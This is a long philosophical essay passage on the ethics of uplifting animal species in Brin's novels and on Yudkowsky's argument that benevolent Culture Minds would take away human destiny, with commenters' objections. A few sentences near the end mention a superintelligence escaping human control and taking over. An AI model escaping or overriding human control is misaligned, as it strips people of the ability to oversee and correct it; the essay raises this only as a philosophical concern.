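The traeki's patrons, the Poa, were evidently dissatisfied with them and, according to Fandom, asked another species, the Oallie, to redesign them. The Oallie invented the *master ring*, which gives a stack a sense of "I" and takes control of the other rings. Stacks with master rings became the Jophur, one of the most aggressive and feared species in the galaxy. A few traeki escaped and hid illegally on Jijo, a planet the authorities had closed to settlers.

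Readers can see what the Jophur were like before they were changed, because the traeki on Jijo are still in that earlier form. There is no such comparison for a Culture citizen, so readers can't tell whether the Minds have adjusted her desires. The traeki also show how the species felt about the change, since they dread the Jophur more than anyone else. One of their leaders, Asx, is converted during the story and becomes a Jophur called Ewasx. According to Tropedia, a fan wiki, master rings routinely use torture, which suggests that the older rings haven't simply come to share the new point of view.

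The Poa uplifted the traeki, so they may be partly responsible for the traeki's peacefulness, just as master rings later made the Jophur aggressive. Adding the rings was worse because the traeki could already think and speak. The Poa could have consulted them first, and the flight of some traeki to Jijo makes it fairly clear that many would have refused.

Every safeguard in the uplift system failed the Jophur. They are formidable, and a formidable client raises its patron's standing, so concern for reputation would have encouraged the Poa to go ahead with the redesign. No outside body seems to have stopped it. Asking the Jophur would not help either, because the master ring is the part of the stack that would answer.

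### Would the release date still matter?

In Brin's novels, every patron must release its clients by a publicly known date. This gives patrons a selfish reason to behave well, because a client they mistreat may one day be a free neighbour that has warships and remembers how it was treated. Neither Banks nor Clarke gives the guardians' charges a similar release date.

But a fixed end to the indenture helps a client species only if its members might want to leave. A patron could breed a species to love service above everything else. When the indenture ended, its members would volunteer for another 100,000 years, and an official who checked only whether they had agreed would find nothing wrong.

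A designed desire needn't be so complete that a being can't question what it leads to. The Gubru feel a surge of love at the sight of their rulers' coloured feathers, and Brin writes that none of them has ever proposed removing the instinct, although they have long known how to alter genes. The instinct appears to be older than their uplift, but a loyalty built in by a patron would probably be just as hard to give up. Even so, the Gubru official who feels this love in the opening scene of *The Uplift War* also wonders whether other species have better ways of governing themselves.

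The hoon, another species in the later books, suggest what may happen after release. They have clients of their own and a reputation as officious bureaucrats. A breakaway group moved to Jijo to recover something their patrons had taken from them, and there they discovered a passion for boats that seems to be an old instinct. The patrons had suppressed it but not destroyed it. The rest of the hoon, who are just as free in law, still don't know that they are missing anything.

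A release date would greatly benefit neo-chimpanzees and neo-dolphins, who can already mock, doubt and disobey their patrons. A client whose values were more thoroughly designed would need protection much earlier, provided by consorts who examined what the patron was making it want and had the power to stop the work.

The Jophur have presumably completed their indenture, since Brin counts them among the powerful patron species. No patron now prevents them from removing the master rings. When they find free traeki on Jijo, they plan to implant master rings in them too.

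## The ethics of raising a species that cannot consent

In Brin's novels, uplift is an accepted practice, and galactic law regulates what follows it. Brin expects humans to start raising the intelligence of real animals and thinks they should, for reasons he gives in *Will we uplift other species to sapience?* (2014), an essay that grew out of an interview. Earlier writers such as H. G. Wells and Mary Shelley imagined creators who abused the beings they made. Brin wanted to know what might happen if people with modern liberal morals did the uplifting.

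### The helping hand

Brin observes that apes, elephants, sea lions, parrots, crows and even prairie dogs show some simple language or tool use. They evolved these abilities separately, yet all seem to have stopped at about the same level. He infers a "glass ceiling" that only humans have broken through. Because this is so rare, he thinks humans owe the other species a helping hand. In *Toward sapience*, Brin (2021) adds octopuses to the list and suggests that humans may be the galaxy's one chance of an "elder race" that could rescue everyone else.

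The clustering may reflect how much energy clever brains use, as a reader commenting on the 2021 essay suggests, rather than a "ceiling" that holds the animals down. The human brain uses about a fifth of a person's daily calories. If a cleverer crow needed more extra food than its cleverness helped it find, crows would stay at the level of intelligence that suits them. Animals need help to become cleverer only if they are stuck at their present level, and they may instead be well suited to it.

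Brin takes seriously the objection that other species have their own dignity and styles of intelligence. He would stop if uplift destroyed these. But he proposes to change only a small, selected population, which would soon become a separate species, while humans restored the original species' habitats and numbers.

Deliberately leaving nearly all dolphins unchanged answers the fear of losing them as they are, but it weakens the argument that humans have a duty to help dolphins, because the programme does little for those left unchanged. Most of the benefit would go to members of a new species, who would have had no claim on anyone if humans had never created them.

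Brin also insists that uplift be done in the open, with opponents searching for every flaw. He reads Michael Crichton's thrillers about disastrous inventions as warnings against doing new things in secret. If public science forbids uplift, he expects someone to try it privately. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, he says that only a worldwide surveillance state could stop people from implanting altered chimpanzee embryos in surrogate mothers, and that he expects the early results to be poor.

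Openness would be a great improvement on the Overlords' secrecy, and hostile critics would probably catch many mistakes. But all the critics would be human, and the dolphins would know nothing about the programme even if it published every result.

### The generations in between

The objection Brin finds most compelling concerns the animals born between the first experiments and the finished species. He concedes that these generations would go through "awkward fits and starts" and some pain, however lovingly humans proceeded. He told Scientific American to expect "a lot of pain".

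An uplifted ape might understand enough to want a conversation but have no other ape like her to talk to. A dog with a nearly human mind would still live only about twelve years. For this reason, one of Brin's readers argues that humans should lengthen animals' lives before raising their intelligence.

Brin replies with an idea from Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine. Every generation, Brin says, exists to be good ancestors, suffering what it must so its grandchildren may benefit. Dolphin parents make similar choices every day, he argues, and if they could foresee what their descendants might become, "I think they would volunteer."

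Many people accept hardship for their grandchildren, and others rightly admire them for it. But if a mother works nights to put her children through college because her employer forces her to, the employer can't claim the credit she would deserve for choosing to do it, even if her children graduate. Brin puts humans in the employer's position, since they impose hardship on the species they uplift for the sake of its descendants.

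The comparison with dolphin parents is also flawed because in uplift the sacrifice falls on the calf. A dolphin mother goes hungry to feed and protect her calf, whereas an uplift programme makes the calf suffer for the sake of descendants that neither of them will ever meet. If her behaviour is evidence of anything, it suggests that she would keep her calf out of the programme.

It is also unclear when the sacrifices would end, since every generation is an ancestor of the next. Brin closes his essay by warning people not to bind their children to the present generation's vows and obsessions, because those children will be smarter and better, but an uplift programme would bind another species' children to a human plan.

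Brin could reply more convincingly that wild dolphins also suffer from shark attacks, hunger and disease, so the fair comparison is with the life an animal would otherwise have had. If the early neo-dolphins lived at least as well as their wild cousins, nobody would be sacrificing them, and Brin wouldn't need to appeal to good ancestors. A programme could make this a rule and stop breeding whenever a generation fell below the standard. The rule would slow progress, and the programme might never produce a dolphin who could command a starship.

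### Three kinds of consent

Brin appeals to *hypothetical consent* when he says that dolphins would volunteer if they could foresee the result, and a defender of Contact might do the same. *Actual consent* requires a being to understand an offer, be free to refuse it, and accept it. *Retrospective consent* is a being's approval of something already done to it, so the approval comes too late to prevent it. A woman gives retrospective consent when she is glad that her parents made her practise the piano.

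No animal can consent to uplift. The futurist George Dvorsky accepts this in *All Together Now* (2006), though he argues that humans have a duty to uplift the most intelligent species. He describes a house in Iowa where eight bonobos communicate through touch screens with more than 250 symbols. They watch the front door on a camera and decide who may come in. But Dvorsky also cites a psychologist, Thomas Suddendorf, who doubts that bonobos can grasp the past or the future. If Suddendorf is right, bonobos can hardly agree to a breeding programme that will last for generations.

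Hypothetical consent works best when others know what a being already wants. A vet can vaccinate a dog without its permission because the dog plainly wants to avoid pain. A dolphin wants fish, company and a safe calf, but no one can infer from these wants whether she would like to be sapient. Brin asks what dolphins would want if they could envision exploring alien seas. But a dolphin who could imagine those seas and long to see them would already have much of the mind that uplift is meant to give her, so Brin is in effect asking a neo-dolphin.

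### Choosing without knowing your species

Dvorsky bases his version of hypothetical consent on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or psychology. Rawls thought they would follow *maximin*, a cautious strategy of picking the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

Dvorsky extends Rawls's veil of ignorance so that the people choosing don't know their own species either. He argues that someone who might turn out to be a great ape or a dolphin in a world run by humans would insist on uplift if the technology existed. He treats the technology as a *primary good*, Rawls's term for things people need whatever their plans in life, and says that animals have lost the "species lottery". He concludes that humanity can assume it has the animals' consent.

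Dvorsky mentions critics who think a just society would let animals be happy as animals. He answers that once uplift is possible, withholding it denies them something they need for liberty and political participation. But a chimpanzee in a forest has no political institutions to take part in. Her lack of human abilities mainly hurts her when she has to live among humans, who may hunt her, experiment on her or cut down the forest. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance could ask humans to stop doing these things, which would be much less risky than asking for a different brain.

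Maximin may even count against uplift. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be a wild ape, a successful neo-ape or a failed attempt. If the failed attempts have the worst lives, a cautious chooser would reject the programme to avoid becoming one. Dvorsky sets aside the question of how uplift would happen, but his argument depends on the answer.

### Asking the animal afterwards

Dvorsky also suggests "uplift sampling", in which humans would uplift a few individuals and ask them whether the change was desirable. These animals could report what nobody else could know, such as whether they were lonely, frightened or in constant pain.

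Approval from uplifted animals would be weak evidence that humans had been right to change them. An uplifted ape would judge her old way of life by standards that uplift had given her. Few adults would agree to become toddlers again, but this doesn't show that toddlers are badly off. Animals that died or never learned to speak also couldn't give their opinion. And people can be glad to exist while condemning how they came to exist, as the child of a forced marriage may. If the designers can shape temperament as well as intelligence, they could build in approval, as the master rings do for the Jophur.

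An uplifted ape's disapproval would be more informative than her approval, because her makers would have had every reason to make her contented. If she still said that uplift was a mistake, people should believe her. Asking a sample of uplifted apes could therefore give humans a good reason to stop, but only a weak reason to go ahead.

Dvorsky's best example of informed testimony involves humans. In 2006, nearly eighty Nukak, a nomadic people, left the Colombian jungle and asked to join the settled population. When asked if they were sad to leave, one man laughed and said they could not be happier. Dvorsky values their answer because they had lived in the jungle. But whatever pressures lay behind the move, the Nukak judged it with the minds they had always had. An ape altered as an embryo would have no earlier life to compare with her new one. Dvorsky says that an uplifted animal could remember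 her former self as an adult remembers childhood, but that could only be true of an animal altered partway through her life.

Alex Tolley, another of Brin's readers, proposes giving animals external devices that would add abilities such as speech. He prefers them because they are reversible and therefore less dangerous. They might also help with consent, because researchers could take an ape's device away and see whether, without its help, she went to fetch it. She might only want the treats that came with it, so this would fall short of actual consent, but it would come closer than any of the other proposals to asking the animal herself.

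### Is there a duty to uplift?

Parents vaccinate young children without their consent because they have a duty to protect them. A strong enough duty to animals might similarly justify enhancing them without consent. Chan (2009) argues in *Should we enhance animals?* that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals. Someone who thinks nobody has a duty to enhance humans can accept this claim without having to enhance animals. But people who think they owe enhancement to their own children need a reason to deny it to an ape.

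The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that the strength of a being's interest in a future benefit depends partly on how closely its present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. A very large increase in intelligence would break most of that connection. An ape therefore has only a weak interest in becoming a being that can do philosophy, and McMahan concludes that there is "no significant reason" to enhance an animal for its own sake.

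If McMahan is right that an ape has only a weak interest in being uplifted, even a perfect advocate for the ape would not press for it. But he acknowledges that, by the same argument, a human fetus with severe cognitive limitations would have only a weak interest in a treatment that gave it normal abilities. Most people would think there was a very strong reason to treat it.

McMahan agrees that there is a strong reason to choose the better of two possible lives, but he says it is *impersonal*, meaning that it is better for the better life to be lived, whoever lives it. Defenders of uplift could try to apply this reason to apes. However, McMahan thinks we should be able to accept it without accepting any significant reason to create an extra life. Many of the animals in Brin's special population would be extra, because humans would breed them for the project while the wild species continued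 alongside them.

Uplift would probably also raise an animal's *moral status*, which is roughly how much weight others should give its interests. *Is Moral Status Good for You?*, a chapter on the ethics of enhancement, considers whether this would benefit the animal. On one view it would, because moral status protects against harm. On another, moral status is like an expensive taste, because the more others owe someone, the harder it is to treat her properly. Both views fit Brin's neo-chimpanzees. Nobody would put one like Fiben in a zoo, but the probationers whom the Uplift Board forbids to have children can feel a humiliation that a zoo chimpanzee on contraceptives can't.

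In practice, scientists may raise animals' intelligence for reasons unrelated to duty. *The moral status of cognitively enhanced monkeys and other novel beings* identifies primates as the most likely candidates, because researchers studying disease want animal brains that are more like human ones. *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research* cites a 2013 experiment in which mice with human glial cells, brain cells that support neurons, did better than ordinary mice on tests of learning and memory. Although these mice were nowhere near sapient, the researchers had not altered them for the animals' benefit.

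Dvorsky worries that people might design animals for dangerous or demeaning work and make them incapable of minding it, creating what he calls "happy slaves". To prevent this, he wants the law to recognise the most intelligent animals as persons and to ban changes that deliberately limit them. That protection seems worth having whether or not anyone has a duty to uplift animals.

### Does leaving animals alone need a defence?

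Dvorsky thinks it would be hypocritical for humans to enhance themselves and leave other intelligent species behind. If humans could uplift dolphins safely, declining to do so would also be a choice. For cases like this, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggest the *reversal test*, which means considering whether a change in the opposite direction would be welcome. Few people would want to make dolphins slightly less intelligent. Anyone who opposes both changes should therefore explain why the present level is best.

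There is a reasonable case against uplifting dolphins, whose minds evolved along with their bodies, food and social lives. They can enjoy most of what they need from humans, such as cleaner water and fewer fishing nets, as ordinary dolphins. Brin points out that the dinosaurs perished because they had no space programme, but if humans learn to deflect asteroids, they can protect every species at once.

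Without uplift, dolphins would remain permanently dependent on humans, which is probably the best reason to consider it. Like the Culture's citizens, they would be safe only while their guardians remained kind, but they couldn't protest or move to another society if that changed. Uplifted dolphins could speak for themselves and perhaps for wild dolphins.

This is a good reason to want such a species to exist, but it doesn't justify making thousands of animals miserable to produce it. The likely suffering of the intermediate generations is enough to justify withholding uplift for now. If someone found a safe method, especially a reversible one, withholding uplift would be harder to justify.

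### When the charge can answer

Hypothetical consent is a substitute for an answer that the animal can't give. Once a generation understands the programme, its members can accept or refuse it themselves, and humans' guesses about their answer should no longer count. The humans in Brin's novels ignore this, since their Uplift Board still controls breeding long after neo-chimpanzees can speak for themselves. A fair programme would let them take control of their own uplift at that point, even if they chose to stop before humans considered it finished.

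An adult human can accept or refuse before being changed. Suppose a guardian offers to make a woman far more intelligent, certain that she will be grateful, and she understands the offer and refuses. The guardian may give her more information and ask again, but it can't overrule her by appealing to what a wiser version of her would say. Nor can it change her anyway and cite her later gratitude as justification, because that gratitude would come from a mind it had altered against her wishes.

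If she says yes, she still can't know exactly what she will care about afterwards. But unlike the ape, she can agree to a small increase, live with it for a year, and then decide whether she wants more.

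## The argument that kind Minds take away human destiny

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants everyone now alive to have the chance to raise their intelligence in small steps, which would let them keep control of what they become. He thinks that creating beings like the Culture's Minds first would take that chance away, however kind the Minds were.

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Amputation of Destiny*, a December 2008 essay in his Fun Theory series. *Original Sequences*, a contents list of his early writing, places it eleventh in the series. The essays are about what would make life worth living once technology had removed most of its present hardships. Yudkowsky told a critic that he had two reasons for writing them. He wanted to win over people who reject life extension, or even life itself, because they can't imagine a future in which they would be happy. He also wanted to show that the present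 world is badly arranged for human flourishing, which he regards as evidence against religion.

In a series like that he had to deal with Banks, whom he calls "the one to beat" among writers of utopias. He has several lesser complaints about the Culture, such as that its people don't become more intelligent with age and that Minds give them what they ask for instead of telling them to work out how to get it. His main complaint is that humans and Minds share the same world.

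### The extra lion

Yudkowsky explains the complaint through *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* (1950), the first of C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children enter Narnia, where a witch has imposed a hundred years of winter, and become its kings and queens after her defeat. But the talking lion Aslan, who stands for Christ, gathers the army before they reach him and kills the witch himself. In Yudkowsky's view, the children play no real part in the victory, and the plot would make more sense if they had raised and led the army themselves. He thinks Christianity has the same flaw, but that the "extra lion" is easier to see in Narnia.

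He is a little unfair to the book. Aslan is away for most of the final battle, and Peter, the eldest child, leads the army. His brother Edmund smashes the wand the witch has been using to turn her enemies to stone, and Peter says afterwards that they would have lost without Edmund. So the children do something that matters, but only because Aslan left it to them. Edmund could be proud of what he did and still wonder why Aslan, who can bring statues back to life, needed him to deal with the wand.

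Several people who commented on *Amputation of Destiny* rejected the comparison with Narnia. One pointed out that Aslan made Narnia's creatures, whereas the Minds descend from machines that people made, so they continue a story that humans began. The same commenter observed that Narnia has one lion with one plan, while the Culture has millions of Minds with no single goal. Another commenter, conscious bob, added that citizens befriend some Minds, dislike others, and have equal status with them.

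These differences make the Culture much freer than Narnia, but they don't give its humans anything essential to do. Having many Minds with different plans leaves them as idle as the children are under a single Aslan.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky presents much of his case as a quarrel with imaginary readers. Set out in order, it has seven premises:

1. People with ordinary human emotions need to be needed, and want a central part in deciding and making their own future.
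2. The Minds don't need humans, because they can do anything humans do, better and faster.
3. When superior beings act in the same setting as humans, the important outcomes come to depend on the superior beings, even if they are kind.
4. Charitable work can't make up for losing the central part, since the Minds would be better at that too.
5. If people now alive could have the health, wealth, freedom and prospects of growth that Minds might bring, but without any Minds, they would prefer it.
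6. A superintelligence that is not a person could provide those benefits.
7. Nobody should take from the living, on his own authority, something they would rather keep and don't have to lose.

Therefore, nobody should create Minds until the people now alive have had the chance to grow and to decide what sort of beings will share their world.

The premises about being needed explain what might be wrong with life in the Culture. The premises about alternatives and authority concern a decision that someone has yet to make, so they apply to the Culture much less well. A citizen born long after the first Minds can't complain that anyone took the central role from her. By her time, getting rid of the Minds would mean exiling or killing persons who have as much right to live there as she does. "Amputation" accurately describes only what happens to people who were alive before the Minds.

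### What the argument does not claim

Yudkowsky objects that the Minds' decisions and discoveries are the ones that matter, which would remain true even if the Minds obeyed every law. He expects readers to mistake this for a more familiar criticism. One of his imaginary readers assumes that he objects to Minds lying to people and using them as pawns, and proposes laws against big minds interfering with small ones. Such laws would deal with the *Sleeper Service*'s matchmaking and, if humans could really enforce them, might even deal with Pettit's worry about domination.

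He hopes humans will become as capable as Minds, and he accepts that the new people they eventually create might be that capable from the start.

He also doesn't believe that superior beings ruin human life just by existing. He thinks reality is so vast that it must already contain minds far greater than his, and that doesn't trouble him. He is concerned about superior beings on the same "playing field". A mother loses nothing if there are better mothers in other cities, but she would have a grievance if one of them moved in and took over raising her children, even if the children did well.

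### The same world without Minds

Yudkowsky separates the Minds from what they provide by asking readers to imagine a society with the Culture's technology, wealth, freedom and long, healthy lives, but no Minds "to usurp the role of main character". He suggests that readers would prefer this society to the Culture.

Someone with a bodyguard could similarly ask whether she would still want him in the house if she could be just as safe without him. If not, she puts up with his presence to be safe, however polite he is.

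Yudkowsky imagines a reader objecting that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything they provide. He answers that this objection admits the Minds are a necessary evil. But that doesn't follow, because people can need a thing for one reason and value it for another. A farmer needs his dog to manage the sheep, but he might well keep the dog even if a machine could herd them.

Some people would keep the Minds too. One commenter said he would definitely want superintelligences nearby, even if he already had health, a long life and the promise of growth, because they would add diversity. The test question makes this answer easy to overlook because it describes the Minds only as rivals for the central role, when they are also company. A doctor might not want to work in a hospital with the same cure rate if none of her colleagues were better than her, because she would have nobody to learn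 from.

However, the doctor can hope to catch up with her colleague, while a citizen of the Culture almost never catches up with a Mind. The test question is therefore most persuasive when the gap is permanent, as it is in Banks's books. If humans could close the gap, many more of them might be glad to have Minds around.

A reader who gives the answer Yudkowsky hopes for has said which world she prefers, but not how strongly. She might only slightly prefer a Culture without Minds, and still choose a Culture with Minds over a world that has cancer and war.

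### Good works as an excuse for living

Banks provides some of the best evidence for the claim that people need to be needed. In a passage of *Consider Phlebas* that Yudkowsky quotes, the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources is "the urge not to feel useless". The Culture's "sole justification" for its people's comfortable life is the good works of Contact.

Yudkowsky calls justifying the Culture's way of life by rescuing others "a rather unstable moral position". If life in the Culture is good enough, it needs no outside justification, and if it isn't, the Culture should change it. He adds that the task of rescuing people eventually ends. A society that lived for rescue would have some reason to be sorry when the last victim was safe. Since the Minds could do the rescuing better without human help, the humans who take part do so mostly for their own benefit.

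The dilemma depends on what "justification" means. Yudkowsky takes it to mean whatever makes a life worth living, but Banks may have meant what entitles people to live in luxury while their neighbours suffer. A rich woman who gives away half her income may be justifying her wealth without doubting that her life is worth living, and if poverty ended she could enjoy what she had left. On this reading, the Culture could also go on enjoying its luxury if no one needed its help. But Banks writes about uselessness in the preceding sentence, so Yudkowsky is probably right that the Culture does good works partly to relieve the sense of uselessness that remains in a comfortable life.

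### Do the Minds need humans?

In the same passage, Banks says that the machines share the urge not to feel useless. Yudkowsky quotes this without discussing it, and conscious bob wondered whether the Minds themselves yearn for a purpose. Banks's remark suggests that the Minds do need humans in one sense, since looking after them is a way of being useful. This is unlikely to console the humans, because few people take pride in giving someone else the work of looking after them.

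Another commenter tried an economic argument. Even if one country is more efficient than another at producing everything, both gain by trading, as long as each concentrates on what it does best relative to the other. Minds might therefore always find it worthwhile to leave some work to humans.

A reply in the same thread uses figures to show why this may fail. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. A Mind gives up two gadgets for every widget it makes, and the human gives up only one, so if the human is there anyway, she should make widgets. But the matter in a human could be used to build another Mind. If a human and a Mind use equal resources, two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, with the human contributing just one of the widgets. Trade therefore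 gives the Minds a reason to employ humans who already exist, but no reason to want humans to exist.

Banks allows a few exceptions. A commenter recalled that a handful of people in the Culture can make the right decision every time, and that the Culture greatly respects them. One of them, Fal 'Ngeestra, advises the Minds in *Consider Phlebas*. She has the sort of importance Yudkowsky wants people to have, but trillions of her fellow citizens do not.

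### Moving the Minds or changing the people

Yudkowsky offers two remedies. Superintelligences could stay out of the places where human-level people live and act, or the human-level people who live alongside them could have different emotions, so that being overshadowed didn't bother them.

He suggests changed emotions mainly for people who don't exist yet, but this still raises the same worry as breeding a client species to love service. People already alive might choose such a change for themselves. One commenter who liked the sound of the Culture told those who would find life there meaningless to modify themselves and leave him alone.

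A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* offers a much more elaborate version. He argues that the wish to be exceptional is competitive, because only a few members of any community can be famous in it. He therefore proposes creating many new people who care little about status, so that everyone now alive can stand out among them. Superintelligences would also run simulated adventures in which each person is the hero. Most of the characters would not be conscious, but those the hero would befriend would be real digital people with false memories, designed to feel glad rather than resentful when they learned the truth.

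An adventure run by a superintelligence would make people feel needed when nobody needed them. The superintelligence would have invented the villain and could end the threat whenever it liked, so the hero would be even less necessary than Edmund was. The friends would be even worse off, because they would exist to complete somebody else's story, and being designed to feel glad about it wouldn't count as consent.

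Keeping superintelligences off the playing field avoids tampering with anyone's feelings, but someone has to enforce their exclusion, because people would eventually learn how to build Minds and some would want to. Another commenter asked whether humans would be allowed to create the Culture if they wished, and which textbooks the authorities would ban to stop them.

### A superintelligence that is nobody

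Yudkowsky wants a *nonsentient* superintelligence to guard the boundary and provide the health and wealth. It would have no experiences and would not be a person, so although it would be enormously powerful, it would not be a character in anybody's story.

Yudkowsky already had another reason for wanting the first superintelligence to have no experiences. To predict what people will do, a superintelligence might simulate them in so much detail that the simulations were themselves conscious. To prevent that, its designers would need what he calls a *nonperson predicate*, a test that picks out computations that are definitely not people. He admits to some confusion on the subject, but he suspects that building a powerful system without experiences is considerably easier than devising this test. He also thinks that nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient mind, because switching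 off a machine that is a person would mean killing someone.

The system would fit Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which a superintelligence would do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Its designers wouldn't have to decide beforehand whether the galaxy should contain Minds.

It isn't obvious how a lack of consciousness would stop the system from overshadowing everyone. If all a doctor's patients go to a machine, she is just as idle whether or not the machine has feelings. A nonsentient system that did everything for people would leave them with as little to do as the Minds would, and with less company. A commenter called Zubon noticed that the proposal avoids this by assuming a computer that "can but will not" make human effort pointless. People still have a role because the system holds back, and a considerate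 Mind could do the same.

A nonsentient system would have two advantages over a considerate Mind. People could restrict or redesign it without wronging it, and nobody would have to live a diminished life for the humans' sake, as a Mind might if it spent centuries pretending to be less capable than it was.

The nonsentient system is also a reply to the commenter who thought humans need Minds to protect them from human tyrants. He has a good reason for wanting some superior power, but one that only kept the peace would be enough. It wouldn't have to be a person or run everyone's transport and libraries.

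The economist Robin Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong thing. In a comment on a related essay, collected in *All of Robin_Hanson2's Comments + Replies*, he said that he would prefer whatever takes over to be sentient, all else being equal, but that the time to pause is before making something that takes over at all. He seems right about the order of importance. If a superintelligence escaped human control and people died out, a sentient one would at least leave somebody to enjoy the universe.

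Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky, who already considered a safe superintelligence terribly hard to build, kept adding conditions to the design. A commenter on the essay made the related point that a team with such high standards might lose the race to a team with lower ones. These objections make it less likely that anyone will be able to choose a nonsentient superintelligence, and the argument depends on that choice, but they don't show that having one would be bad. If the only real alternatives were kind Minds or something much worse, Yudkowsky's imaginary reader would be right to accept the Minds.

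A commenter named haig suggested avoiding the problem by making humans wiser and more intelligent first, over several generations if necessary. Another replied that people have been trying to produce reliably good humans for at least four thousand years and still have no consistent method, whereas working software might be provably correct and easy to copy.

### Growing up at different speeds

Under Yudkowsky's plan, people would grow towards the level of Minds at a *eudaimonic rate* (from the Greek for flourishing), a pace of growth in intelligence at which a person's life goes well throughout. He gives no figure, and the rate would presumably differ from person to person. Someone who became a thousand times more intelligent overnight might stop caring about everyone she knew, as the children in *Childhood's End* did, while someone who never grew would be in the position of the Culture's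 citizens.

Zubon objected that this only postpones the problem. Among six billion people, someone will flourish on extremely fast growth, or will demand it anyway. That person will soon be as capable as a Mind, and everyone else will be outmatched again. Zubon also thought it morally odd to limit one person's intelligence because another isn't ready for anyone so clever.

Yudkowsky replied that he had considered this, and that a *singleton*, a single authority with no rivals, could either separate the people who grow too fast from everyone else or slow their experience of time.

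To illustrate the second solution, suppose Ann and Ben both run as software. Ann does best when she gains ten units of intelligence for each year she experiences, and Ben when he gains two. After ten years at the same speed, Ann has gained a hundred units and Ben twenty. Now suppose the singleton runs Ann at a fifth of Ben's speed. In ten calendar years, Ben experiences ten years and gains twenty units, while Ann experiences two years and also gains twenty. Both have grown by the same amount, each at the pace that suits them. To keep everyone level, the singleton has to set each person's speed so that speed multiplied by preferred growth rate is the same for everyone.

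Yudkowsky argued that without some coordination, people might have to grow faster than they liked to keep up with others. Athletes face the same problem with drugs. Most would rather not take them, but if some do, the rest must join in or lose. A ban that everyone obeys leaves nearly all of them freer to compete as they prefer. This is a reasonable answer to Zubon's moral point, because one person's unlimited growth can restrict another person.

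The method has drawbacks, though. Ann has missed eight years of Ben's life and can't easily talk with him because she lives at a fifth of his speed. One commenter predicted that a society like this would split according to who could interact with whom. Another thought that everyone would want their own time to run as fast as possible.

Both solutions also bring back a guardian, because something has to measure Ann's growth and control her clock, whether she agrees or not. She could fairly say that this guardian has taken away part of her destiny to protect other people's. Hanson had complained that another of Yudkowsky's essays reinforced the image of "a God to rule us all", and the singleton sounds rather like one. Separation seems the better choice. Ann could grow as fast as she liked somewhere else, and the others could follow when they were ready. Separating the fastest growers would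 have much the same effect as Subliming, which Yudkowsky disliked as a plot device.

Julian Morrison, another commenter, doubted that growing up would help. He thought the Minds were hardly better off than the humans, since they could only choose between driving a celestial truck and tinkering at the edges of other people's civilisations. If he is right, people who grew into Minds would find their lives just as empty. But the Minds in the novels decide whether to start wars and which societies to change, so they have the role in shaping the future that Yudkowsky thinks humans should keep.

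### Only a wish list?

Hanson objected more generally that Yudkowsky's intuitions about good futures differed from those of many readers of the blog where the essay appeared, and probably even more from those of humanity at large. He saw little sign that this was because Yudkowsky had got closer to *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases agree after careful revision. Hanson asked what the point was of hearing Yudkowsky's "wish lists" without arguments that engaged with moral philosophy.

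Yudkowsky replied that he had described what was wrong with the Culture and offered Narnia as a simple case where the same fault was obvious. He didn't see how anyone could argue about *terminal values*, the things people want for their own sake, except by sharing the mental images that bring out a preference. He invited Hanson to state a contrary view and say what a better argument for it would look like.

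He is right that nobody can prove a terminal value from facts alone, and moral philosophers routinely use imaginary cases. But these cases can mislead. In a comment reproduced on a page of quotations titled *eliezer yudkowsky*, Hanson says that fictional dilemmas can shift people's moral beliefs depending on which ones they read and in what order, especially if the writer is good. The Narnia example may have this effect, since Yudkowsky calls the children "snot-nosed" and leaves out Edmund and the wand, so a reader may agree with him partly because of how he tells the story. A fairer test would also include cases that suggest the opposite, such as the doctor who likes having a better colleague.

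Another commenter, Carl, suggested that growing up with science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism might have given Yudkowsky unusual values. Anyone's upbringing could have that effect, and Hanson admits that his own tastes come partly from childhood. He concludes that these tastes have no special authority and says he will let them change as far as he can.

Hanson holds a contrary view, quoted on the page *value deathism*, that it is acceptable, though not ideal, if the values of humanity's descendants deviate from present ones, as present values have deviated from those of earlier generations. Someone who thinks this will be less alarmed by Minds inheriting the future. Hanson later accused people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on otherness and control, finds parts of the accusation implausible but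 thinks Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort". Yudkowsky's plan invites the accusation, because people who decide how to populate a galaxy are making an enormous decision for others who can't yet object.

Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson also covers less of the argument than he implies. Whether a world without Minds would be better may be a matter of terminal values, but the claim that humans need to be needed is partly psychological, so evidence can count for or against it. One commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of people believe in all-powerful beings who look after human welfare. Many believers say that this belief gives their lives meaning, which is some evidence against the view that a kind superior being takes meaning away.

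The example of religious believers is weaker evidence against this argument than it looks, because believers still have to cook, raise their children and fight their own wars. Whatever they think of God's power, they live as though nearly all the ordinary work is theirs. If God answered every prayer immediately, their position would be more like that of the Culture's citizens, and nobody knows how they would feel about it.

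### Whose story is it?

The commenter who wanted Minds for the sake of diversity also said he wouldn't be the main character anyway, so he had no reason to care who was. Very few people have ever had a leading part in history, so if that is what the Minds take, almost no one alive would lose anything.

Yudkowsky could answer that the main character is humanity as a whole. Most people have never written a law or made a discovery, but they may still be glad that humans did these things and sorry if the chance were gone. Someone who never plays for the national team can still mind if foreigners replace it. On that view, Zubon's fast grower is no longer a problem, since she is human and her success belongs to the human story. But Yudkowsky tried to keep fast growers from overshadowing the rest, so he evidently cares about each person's part as well.

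Hanson wrote elsewhere that virtually everyone is influential in absolute terms, even if two hundred people do similar work in the same office, because an employer would hardly pay someone whose work made no difference. The trouble, he thought, comes from people who want to influence a substantial percentage of the world. He meant this as a criticism of Yudkowsky's ambitions, but it also shows what the Minds could take from an ordinary person. A Mind could do her job and everyone else's, and the office would run better without her, so she would lose her absolute influence, though her percentage of the world's influence was already tiny.

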